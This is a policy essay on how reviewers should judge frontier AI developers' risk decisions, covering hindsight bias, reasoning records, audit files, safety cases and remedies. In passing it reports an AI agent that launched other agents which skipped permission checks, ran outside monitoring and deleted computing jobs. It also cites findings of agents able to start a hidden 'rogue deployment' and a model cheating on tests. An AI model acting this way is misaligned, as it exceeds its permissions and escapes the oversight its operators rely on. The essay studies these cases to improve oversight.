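Regulators could specify now what counts as adequate care, or keep the laws general and let reviewers build a standard one decision at a time, as judges did with negligence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma," because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices while they disclose evidence that can support better rules later.

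Early rules can fail to address important risks. When the coal barges sank, federal law already required some ships to carry radio transmitters so that they could call for help, but it didn't require tugs to carry receivers for weather reports. An AI rule written for chatbots would probably suit agents that work alone for days poorly. Developers may also train their models to pass a detailed test without making them any safer.

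The case for acting now is that courts developed negligence law through many accidents, nearly all small enough for society to absorb, and they can't learn about catastrophic risk that way. Developers can also fairly expect to know what is required of them before they release a model, rather than after someone sues. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 foundational but limited, and questions whether a law centered on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk.

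The reviews published so far would also make poor precedents. Judges explain which test they applied, so later judges can follow it or say why they won't. METR has not named its test, so another evaluator could read all of its reviews and still not know how strong an argument has to be to pass.

Regulators can combine approaches. They could require cheap precautions now, such as a senior risk officer and safeguard tests that last as long as a real attack might, because these are justified whether the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000. Capability thresholds are harder to set and go out of date faster, so regulators could leave them to reviewers for now, provided that reviewers publish the standard they applied and their reasons.

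The House draft offers another way to limit the damage from a bad rule. It would let the Commerce Department set thresholds and assessment methods by regulation. That power and the draft's transparency requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Congress would have to review the rules again after seeing how they worked, but it might also let them lapse just as the models became more dangerous.

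## Hindsight and outcome bias in reviews after the fact

Most reviews of AI risk determinations happen after release, when the reviewer already knows something about how the model has behaved. That knowledge can bias the review in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable once people know it happened. Outcome bias makes a decision look better or worse depending on how it turned out, even to people who agree on what the decision-maker could have foreseen.

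Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that attackers will get past a filter within a year, accepts that risk and releases the model. Attackers succeed in the third month. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the developer should have put the chance at 30%. A reviewer with outcome bias agrees that 5% was a fair estimate, but judges the decision more harshly than if the filter had held. Hindsight bias mostly affects how a reviewer reads the evidence, while outcome bias affects how the reviewer judges the developer's decision.

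### Experiments on hindsight

Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiment in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. The uninformed group gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimates were 21% in the uninformed group and 38% among those told the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still rated it more likely than uninformed people did.

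The effect has held up well. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average of 0.39.

An effect of that size can change a verdict when the decision is close to a threshold. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. The precaution was worth its cost only if the chance of a flood was above 10%, so someone who would have estimated 8% in advance needs to shift by only a few percentage points to change sides. Among people who judged in advance, 24% wanted the city to take the precaution. Among those told that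 the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent.

Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a prisoner whom a trial court had penalized for a baseless lawsuit, learned one of three results of the appeal, and then said which result had been most likely. Of the judges told that the appeals court had upheld the penalty, 82% said that result had been the most likely, compared with 28% and 40% of the judges in the other two groups.

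However, the same three researchers found a partial exception in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011). Judges who knew that a police search had turned up evidence thought this outcome had been more likely than other judges did, but they ruled on the legality of the search in much the same way. One plausible reason is that the law on searches is detailed enough to keep judges from relying on their sense of the odds. Reviewers of AI risk have no comparable body of law.

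### Experiments on outcomes

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by giving participants the probabilities. In one case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a 55-year-old man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The surgeon went ahead. Participants rated the decision more highly if the man survived than if he died, although most said that the outcome shouldn't matter.

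The effect in Baron and Hershey's first experiment was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found an effect of nearly 0.8. In the original, each participant rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them to be consistent. In the replication, each participant saw only one kind of outcome, as does a reviewer investigating a single incident.

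Expertise doesn't remove the bias either. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They had 112 practicing anesthesiologists rate the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

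Some influence from outcomes is legitimate. Suppose 20% of developers are careless, and that an incident follows 30% of careless releases but only 5% of careful ones. Someone who knows only that an incident occurred should conclude that there is a 60% chance the developer was careless:

(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.60

A reviewer who has read the test logs and internal memos has much better evidence of how careful the developer was than one who knows only that an incident occurred. If the logs show thorough work, the incident should change that reviewer's opinion far less.

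### Careless decisions that turn out well

Catastrophes are rare, so reviewers of AI developers will more often approve a poor decision because nothing happened than condemn a sound one because something did. A good outcome is almost no evidence of a good decision when bad decisions nearly always turn out well too. Suppose careless releases have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and careful ones a 0.1% chance. If 20% of developers are careless, a year without a catastrophe should lower the probability that a given developer is careless from 20% to about 19.9%.

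People tend to give decision-makers too much credit for good outcomes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, includes an experiment in which students, NASA staff and space contractors evaluated an invented manager who skipped investigating a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because of how it happened to be facing the sun. In a third, it faced the wrong way and was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

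Near misses can also make people take more risk. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, 2011) describes an experiment in which people controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a sandstorm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups said they understood that the risk was 40%, so knowing about the earlier storms changed how people felt about the risk without changing their estimate of it.

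People's response to a near miss depends on how they understand it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became less cautious if they saw the near miss as a disaster that had been avoided, but more cautious if they saw it as one that had almost happened. One of Anthropic's recent incidents could be described either way. According to the cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. A manager could accurately report either that the company lost some computing jobs and then added controls, or that nobody knew about the agents until one of them broke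 something.

### Eleven months without a filter

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it relied on classifiers that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that until April of that year these classifiers had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed requests that the classifiers would have caught.

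Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors," the attackers its safeguards against known weapons were meant to stop. It added that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired such a person, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

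Hindsight bias makes the gap look obvious to a reviewer who knows which flag failed. In May 2025, Anthropic's staff faced many possible failures, and some of the others may have looked more urgent. The reviewer therefore can't conclude from the gap alone that the original finding was unreasonable. The gap does show that the finding was partly wrong, because the fault already existed when Anthropic activated the protections.

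The fairer test is whether an ordinary check at the time would have revealed the fault. Anthropic knew that it employed vendors and that their staff talked to its models. A list of every way to reach a model would have included the feedback platforms, and a test request sent through each platform would have shown that the filter was off. Neither check requires predicting what attackers will do, and both take little work compared with building the classifiers. If the company's records show that nobody made such a list, a reviewer can fairly count that against the finding. If staff did test the platforms and a later software change turned the filter off, the original finding would deserve much less blame, though the reported dates suggest that the gap existed from the start.

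The case against Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is stronger. By then the gap had lasted about nine months, and the company was stating how much risk remained across its operations. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface." A reviewer could have pointed out this omission in February, without knowing about the flag, by asking who could use the models and which safeguards applied to them. The omission closely resembles the failure to discuss airbags in *State Farm*.

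The reviewer should not count the full 133 million exchanges against the May 2025 decision, since most of them came later. The relevant considerations at the time were how many people Anthropic expected to use the platforms and for how long. The eleven months are also better evidence of the company's later monitoring than of its original judgment. Mowshowitz was troubled by how long such mistakes last and the scale they reach, and both criticisms apply to what Anthropic did after the decision.

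The good outcome should not count for much in Anthropic's favor either. Suppose one person in a million would use such access to seek help with a biological weapon. Among 50,000 people, the chance that nobody would try is about 95%, so misuse was unlikely however careless the gap was.

The evidence that no misuse took place is also weaker than it appears. A hostile red-teamer's transcripts would probably have been among the 378 that Anthropic only sampled. If ten of those were truly concerning and staff read 30 at random, they had a 43% chance of seeing none of the ten. Anthropic is also reassured that most conversations were short, because it believes serious help with a weapon would take sustained work. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each. Somebody could have spread a long project over many short conversations, and a check of individual messages might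 not have connected them.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy, telling reviewers to ignore the outcome, does very little. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group of participants a jury-style instruction that warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. They found the city negligent about as often as the group without the warning. Fischhoff had no more success in *Perceived Informativeness of Facts* (1977) when he told participants about the bias and asked them to work harder to avoid it. Guilbault and colleagues found no reliable reduction across the studies that had tried to reduce the bias.

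**Keeping reviewers blind to the outcome** has the best support. Anesthesiologists who didn't know an injury was permanent judged the same care much more kindly than those who did. Radiology shows why blinding is needed. *Lung Cancer Detected During a Screening Program Using Four-Month Chest Radiographs* (Muhm et al., 1983) reported that when doctors in a Mayo Clinic program went back to earlier X-rays, they could see about 90% of the tumors in the outer parts of the lungs, but the original readers had not known where to look. A fairer test of a radiologist is to mix the disputed X-ray with ordinary ones and see whether other radiologists notice anything.

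Someone reviewing an AI developer could do something similar with the classifier gap. Ten security engineers who had not heard about it would read a description of Anthropic's safeguards as of May 2025 and write down what they would check before calling them sufficient. If eight mentioned contractors' access, the omission was probably careless, but if only one did, the reviewer should be more forgiving. The reviewer should not ask the engineers directly about contractors, since that would give away the answer. The main difficulty is finding qualified people who don't follow AI news, and after a famous disaster everyone qualified would have heard about it.

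**Freezing the evidence at the decision date** means the reviewer sees only documents that existed then. This protects against false memories. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who sincerely recalls having worried about the feedback platforms all along may be misremembering in the same way.

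However, freezing the documents does not make a reviewer forget the outcome. The biases appeared even though both groups in the flood experiment had the same information about the risk and the anesthesiologists read identical accounts of the care. A frozen file is therefore much more useful to a blind reviewer than to one who knows what happened.

**Listing other ways events could have gone** reduces hindsight bias somewhat, provided that reviewers do it in writing and keep the list short. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses. Among those who were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct, fewer showed the bias if they first had to write one reason why each of the three might be right. But in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found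 that people who had to list ten alternatives ended up more biased than those who listed two. Ten are hard to think of, and the difficulty seems to persuade people that the real outcome was inevitable.

After a disaster, a reviewer might list two ways the same decision could have ended harmlessly, and after a near miss, the reviewer should list two ways it could have ended badly. In the case of the classifier gap, for example, a vendor could have hired someone who wanted a weapon. Doing this for both kinds of outcome would probably improve AI reviews more than doing it only for disasters, though researchers have tested the exercise less on near misses.

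With **separate panels**, one would judge the original decision from a frozen file and the other would judge how dangerous the model is now. The evidence for this approach is indirect. In *An Experimental Investigation of Procedural Issues in Complex Tort Trials* (1990), Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens studied mock juries in a pollution case. Juries that decided the issues one at a time were less likely to find for the injured plaintiffs than juries that heard everything together, but they awarded more when they did. Dividing the questions changed the verdicts, but the experiment can't show which verdicts were more accurate.

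Two panels would also need twice as many experts, and there are few. A single team could get some of the benefit by writing and signing its verdict on the decision before it looks at any later evidence, since reviewers can't unlearn an outcome.

### Later evidence and present danger

A reviewer who asks whether a model is safe today should use everything known today. Ignoring new evidence for the developer's sake would be unfair to everyone the model could harm. In May, METR (2026) accepted a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 partly on the basis of evidence from after the release.

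The classifier gap is important evidence about present danger even if the original finding was reasonable. Anthropic wrote that it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." Suppose a company has ten unchecked access routes, and a reviewer thinks each has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is 18%. If the reviewer raises the estimate to 10% per route after one gap is found elsewhere, the chance of at least one rises to 65%, and fixing the known gap does not lower it.

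Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. A reviewer could use such cases to judge whether today's safeguards face more determined attackers than their designers expected. But the same cases would be unfair evidence against a finding made in May 2025, unless the developer had good reason then to expect such attackers.

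Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low." The new rating is based on what the company knows now, so it does not settle whether "very low" was a reasonable conclusion in February. If a company fears that reviewers will treat every correction as an admission of fault, it has good reason not to publish any.

Anthropic separated its original reasoning from later evidence when it raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covers events up to July 15, 2026, but the main reason for the change was the behavior of Claude Mythos 5 in tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran from July 25 to 28. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. It said that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that the incidents had made it less certain.

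## What a developer must write down for its judgment to be reviewable

Anthropic was able to separate its original reasons for a risk rating from later evidence because it had written those reasons down. A reasoning record is the set of documents, made at the time of a decision, that show the evidence, arguments, doubts and dissent, and who made the decision. Without one, a reviewer has to rely on what people remember.

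The record can be short. In the earlier invented example, a developer's threshold was an uplift of 2.0, its larger trial gave 1.8, and it set aside a smaller trial that gave 2.3. One page would cover the decision:

| Part | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model reach the threshold in version 4 of our framework, in force since March 1: "novices with the model complete twice as many steps"? | Whether the developer used the wording in force when testing began |
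| Evidence and its date | Trial A, 60 people: 1.8 (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Trial B, 24 people: 2.3 (1.5 to 3.5). Results as of June 2, logs attached. | Whether the figures match the logs and include every trial |
| Assumptions | Our participants are about as able as likely attackers. Eight hours is long enough for the model's help to show. | Whether the conclusion survives if an assumption fails |
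| Rejected alternatives | Combining the trials, which gives 1.9. Rejected because 5 of the 12 people with the model in Trial B had laboratory training. Repeating Trial B before release. Rejected because it takes five weeks; we will do it afterward. | Whether the developer had a good reason for each choice |
| Uncertainty | Chance that the true uplift is 2.0 or more: 20% from Trial A alone, 35% from both trials. | Whether the confidence fits the evidence |
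| Dissent | One tester would count Trial B, because nobody had screened Trial A for training either. We then questioned all 60 people in Trial A and found two with training. | Whether the developer answered the objection |
| Decision-maker and interests | Head of safety, June 12. Owns company shares. No bonus depends on the release. | How far to trust a favorable finding |
| What would change the decision | A result of 2.0 or more when we repeat Trial B with untrained people. | Whether the developer later keeps its word |

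A reviewer can recalculate the two percentages from the intervals, assuming normally distributed errors in the logarithm of the uplift. The percentages show that excluding Trial B mattered, even though the best estimate stayed on the same side of the threshold. Using only this page, a reviewer could still object to releasing the model before repeating the trial.

US intelligence agencies adopted a similar list for their analysts in 2007. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reproduces it. Analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives where appropriate. They should also be consistent over time or explain what changed. The specimen lacks this last item. A developer with several models should add it so that a reviewer can see whether the developer treated similar evidence the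 same way last time.

Now suppose the developer had written only this:

> After extensive testing and consultation with an outside expert, we determined that the model remains below the threshold. Uplift in our main trial was 1.8. Our safety team approved this conclusion.

Every sentence is true, but a reviewer could test almost nothing. Only the word "main" hints that a second trial took place. Without an interval, nobody can tell how uncertain the 1.8 is. With 60 participants, there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 2.0 or more, but with 600 the chance would be below 1%. The reviewer also can't tell what the expert advised or whether anyone disagreed. Staff could answer these questions months later, but hindsight would have made their memories less reliable.

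### Different records for different standards

A de novo reviewer mostly needs raw evidence and access to the model. In its pilot assessment of four developers, METR used both to conclude that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge. It did not need to know why any company had judged its own risks as it did. METR's tests of GPT-5 also relied on the model's written reasoning, which a company memo could not have replaced. An AI review of that reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

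A developer that wants to keep de novo review possible should preserve the exact version of the model it tested, along with the prompts, transcripts and scoring code. If it keeps only the scores, a later reviewer can check the arithmetic but not whether the tests drew out the model's full abilities.

Reasonableness review requires the developer to record its reasons when it makes the judgment. A reviewer with every log from Trial B could work out that several participants had laboratory training, but not whether the developer excluded the trial for that reason or because it disliked the result. The *Chenery* rule against substituting new reasons makes sense only if the original ones were written down. A procedural check requires much less, perhaps only dates and signatures, and the weak version above might pass it.

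Developers seldom know in advance which standard a reviewer will apply, so it is safest to keep both the raw evidence and the reasons. Keeping both matters most when the reviewer disagrees with the developer's answer. A de novo reviewer who gets a different figure, such as 2.1, from the same logs will want to know whether the developer considered something the reviewer missed.

### The auditor's file

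Financial auditors must keep records of their work so that inspectors can check it. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard, requires enough information for an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work, its results and the conclusions. The file must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when. In its explanation of the rule, the PCAOB calls this a "reviewability standard." The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), the UK version of ISA 230, has nearly the same test and adds that such an auditor must be able to understand the significant professional judgments.

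An experienced auditor knows how audits work and has studied the company's industry, so the file doesn't have to explain the basics. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator who has run uplift trials elsewhere but has never worked with this developer. A developer could test its record by giving it to such an evaluator and asking them to explain the decision. If the evaluator couldn't explain why Trial B didn't count, the record would need more work.

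Several of AS 1215's detailed rules would transfer easily to AI developers. Work that requires more judgment from the auditor needs fuller documentation. The file must include significant information that contradicts the conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. An auditor can use an oral explanation to clarify written evidence, but not to replace it.

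US auditors must now close the audit file within 14 days of releasing their report, down from 45. For firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024, the shorter limit applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. British auditors have 60 days. In both countries, auditors may not delete anything from a closed file during the required retention period, which is seven years in the United States. They can add material if they record the date, the reason and who added it.

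The PCAOB explains in the Federal Register (2024) that a shorter deadline leaves less opportunity for improper changes and lets inspections begin sooner, and that electronic files take less time to assemble. The Financial Reporting Council's reason for prompt records is that auditors describe their work less accurately if they wait until it is done.

Auditors must gather and finish reviewing their evidence before they release the report, and the 14 days are only for assembling the file. An AI developer following the same rule would write its reasons before releasing a model and lock the record within two weeks after release. A developer that took five months after release, as Anthropic did with its pilot sabotage report, would be writing much of its argument after learning how the model behaved in use.

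### The safety case as a record

An auditor's file preserves what people did, but its parts don't have to add up to an argument. A safety case does. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four components and sketch how a developer might fill them in:

- The scope covers the system and how people will use it. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case allows for one year of improvements in prompting and supporting software. After that the developer needs a new case.
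- The objective is a level of safety, here a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, with the developer's confidence in each.
- The evidence includes test reports with their methods and code, expert consultations, and reports from outsiders who attacked the system.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to prove otherwise. The safety case also has to justify the developer's safety framework. If a model scored 1.8 against a threshold of 2.0, for example, the safety case must explain why a model at 1.9 would be safe to release, which a record of the score and threshold doesn't do.

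A figure like 1 in 10 million can seem more precise than it is. Supporting it from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A reviewer should therefore spend far more time on the claims behind the number than on the number itself. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. They also report little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners in other industries mostly think it does.

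The developer writes a safety case to support a conclusion, and the four components include no separate place for dissent or contrary evidence. The auditors' rules on dissent and contrary evidence would fix this. For each main claim, the developer could list the best objection anyone raised, the reply, and who still disagreed. A reviewer could then see whether the company had considered a gap like the one METR found in Anthropic's argument about automated research.

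### What developers already publish

Published documents supply plenty of evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is 122 pages long, including 36 on frontier risk evaluations and 29 on alignment (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards adds another 25 pages. In the system card, Anthropic also identifies the decision-makers and acknowledges uncertainty about the threshold.

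The card is weaker on the other parts of a reasoning record. Readers learn that a second team criticized the testers' report, but not which criticisms the decision-makers rejected or why. It also doesn't identify a result that would have changed the decision. Anthropic's later risk reports have clearer arguments, with claims that METR could grade individually. But in the dispute over the factor-of-two threshold, only the private version recorded enough of Anthropic's doubts for anyone to review the decision.

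Developers have already accepted that the public and the reviewer can get different versions. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025), sixteen companies promised public transparency unless it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also said they should share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments. A sensible division would give the reviewer the whole record and the public a summary of every part, with the redactions marked.

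METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) describes the information it thinks outsiders need to understand those risks. Its newer proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers producing such information inside companies, including evidence on whether training may hide signs of worse misalignment. METR staff have also helped write two reporting standards, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*. STREAM covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

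These efforts focus on evidence, which suits METR's practice of forming its own view of the risk. They would help less with a reasonableness review, which would also require the developer to disclose the options it rejected and the interests of the people who made the decision. After its four-company pilot, METR called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

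### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, in which people expect to explain how they decided, and outcome accountability, in which they expect others to judge the result. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and asked, among other things, whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think, a difference that is crucial for a reasoning record.

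Laboratory experiments have mostly favored process accountability. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), people who expected to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep putting money into failing investments. An experiment by Pitesa and Thau, described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, is especially relevant to developers with a commercial conflict of interest. Participants made simulated investments for someone else and could choose risky options likely to profit themselves at the other person's expense. Those who expected to explain how they decided made fewer such choices than those who expected to explain the likely outcome.

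However, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. Performance was 0.96 standard deviations better under process accountability on simple tasks, but 0.48 better under outcome accountability on complex ones. Results varied widely within both groups, and only three experiments used simple tasks. Still, judging whether a model is dangerous is a complex task, and it fairly closely resembles one of the complex tasks in the study, a forecasting tournament.

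Catastrophes are too rare for reviewers to hold developers accountable for outcomes alone, but the record can include forecasts that reviewers can score within months, such as what a repeat of Trial B will find. The developer would then have to defend its reasoning during the review and the accuracy of its forecasts once the results are known.

Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when it starts before the decision, when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said. A developer that starts its record after choosing a release date fails most of these conditions. Developers also usually know who will review them, and METR's opinions are easy to look up. Choosing the reviewer at random after the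 record is complete would make it harder for developers to tailor the record to one reviewer's views.

### Objections to keeping the record

Research gives some support to the fear that staff will write records to please reviewers. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of the experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of. Employees usually do know, and can follow an approved procedure even when it is a bad one. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was accurate. Tetlock and Mellers warn of "Potemkin-village facades" of rigor that serve mainly to deflect outside questions.

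A language model can write a persuasive rationale for either answer in minutes, so a polished explanation is weak evidence that anyone thought carefully. Reviewers can compare the record with material that is harder to fake, such as test logs, internal messages from the week of the decision, and forecasts that later proved right or wrong. In the invented case, they could ask for the participant list from Trial B and count the people with laboratory training. A dishonest developer could still falsify its logs, but that would take much more planning than writing a vague paragraph.

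Disclosure may also discourage candor. A tester may not write down a doubt if they expect it to reach an outside reviewer, and perhaps a newspaper. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the US Supreme Court let federal agencies withhold draft opinions on how a proposed rule for industrial cooling water would affect protected species, partly because officials speak less freely if they expect their words to become public.

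That case was about release to the public, and a reviewer who has promised confidentiality is a much smaller audience. A reviewer also doesn't need every early thought. The Financial Reporting Council lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of "incomplete or preliminary thinking." If a developer followed the same rule, testers could speculate freely in discussion, and only those who still disagreed at the end would write a short dissent. A dated dissent could also protect its writer by making it possible to judge later whether they were right. Tetlock and Mellers argue that people who take unpopular positions may suffer for it at first, and that judging accuracy later can compensate them.

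Some of the chilling effect would remain. Even METR, which doesn't work for the companies it assesses, left some unflattering claims out of its four-company pilot when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Employees have more to lose, so they will probably hold back more.

The developer's lawyers will worry about the entry giving a 35% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If someone later used the model in an attack, victims' lawyers would show that figure to a jury. But a missing record is also a legal risk, because a judge may infer, as in the Boeing case, that if helpful evidence isn't in the files, it never existed. A developer that recorded the 35%, explained why it went ahead and repeated the trial promptly would also have a better defense than one that appeared never to have considered whether the model had crossed the threshold.

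The legal worry is harder to answer when lawyers helped write the record. US courts generally let a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but the company may lose that right by showing the advice to an outside evaluator. Federal law lets banks share such documents with their supervisors without losing that right. Legislators could give similar protection to AI developers and approved reviewers, while leaving the underlying test results available to people who sue. Until then, developers should keep legal advice in a separate document so that it doesn't become an excuse for withholding the whole record.

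The last objection, that all this takes time, is true of a full safety case, but the one-page specimen might take two people three days and cost $12,000 at $2,000 a day each. The trials would cost far more. The Financial Reporting Council accepts that documenting every matter an auditor considers is neither necessary nor practicable. For a model that fails even the easiest dangerous tasks, a paragraph with the test results would be enough. The developer should write the full record only for determinations near a threshold, where an undocumented choice such as leaving out Trial B could change the conclusion.

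## What happens when the reviewer disagrees

How strict a standard of review should be depends partly on what the reviewer can do after applying it. Suppose a reviewer reads the one-page record of the invented uplift trials and concludes that the developer should have counted Trial B. If the reviewer can only write to the developer, the model may go on sale anyway, even if the reviewer decided the question afresh. Even a lenient standard matters when the reviewer can stop the release, because a developer with an irrational argument would be blocked from launching.

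### From a private comment to a ban

A reviewer who tells only the developer can safely apply any standard, because a mistaken comment does little harm. But the developer can ignore a correct comment as easily as a mistaken one. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, deals with this by setting a deadline. When it criticizes an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction. An AI evaluator could do the same, but with a limit of perhaps a month, since developers replace their models so quickly.

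Publishing a disagreement puts pressure on the developer, who still doesn't have to answer. English law requires slightly more of government ministers. In 2006 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reported that officials had given misleading information about the security of company pensions. The minister rejected the finding. In *Bradley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a minister needs a rational reason to reject such a finding, and that having a defensible view of his own is not enough. A reviewer with this much influence can still judge the risk afresh, because the developer keeps the final decision and can publish a reply.

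An auditor who objects to one part of a company's accounts can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the errors undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues an adverse opinion. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, which would have been a natural choice for the DeepMind reviewers who couldn't find out how widely the company used its model. The SEC generally doesn't accept accounts with a qualified opinion, so US-listed companies have a strong reason to correct the disputed item first. They can do that only if they can predict what the auditor will accept. A reviewer of an AI developer whose qualified opinion could delay a release should therefore apply a reasonableness standard, and not qualify its opinion just because it would have estimated an uplift of 1.9 where the developer estimated 1.8.

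Courts often send a decision back to the agency for better reasons, which lawyers call a remand. This remedy fits hard-look review because the judge has found a fault in the explanation without working out the right answer. The court can cancel the decision or leave it in force in the meantime. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), an appeals court found the agency's explanation of its license fees inadequate but left the fees in place, after weighing how serious the flaw was against the disruption that canceling them would cause. Remands can change the outcome as well as the explanation. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of remanded cases.

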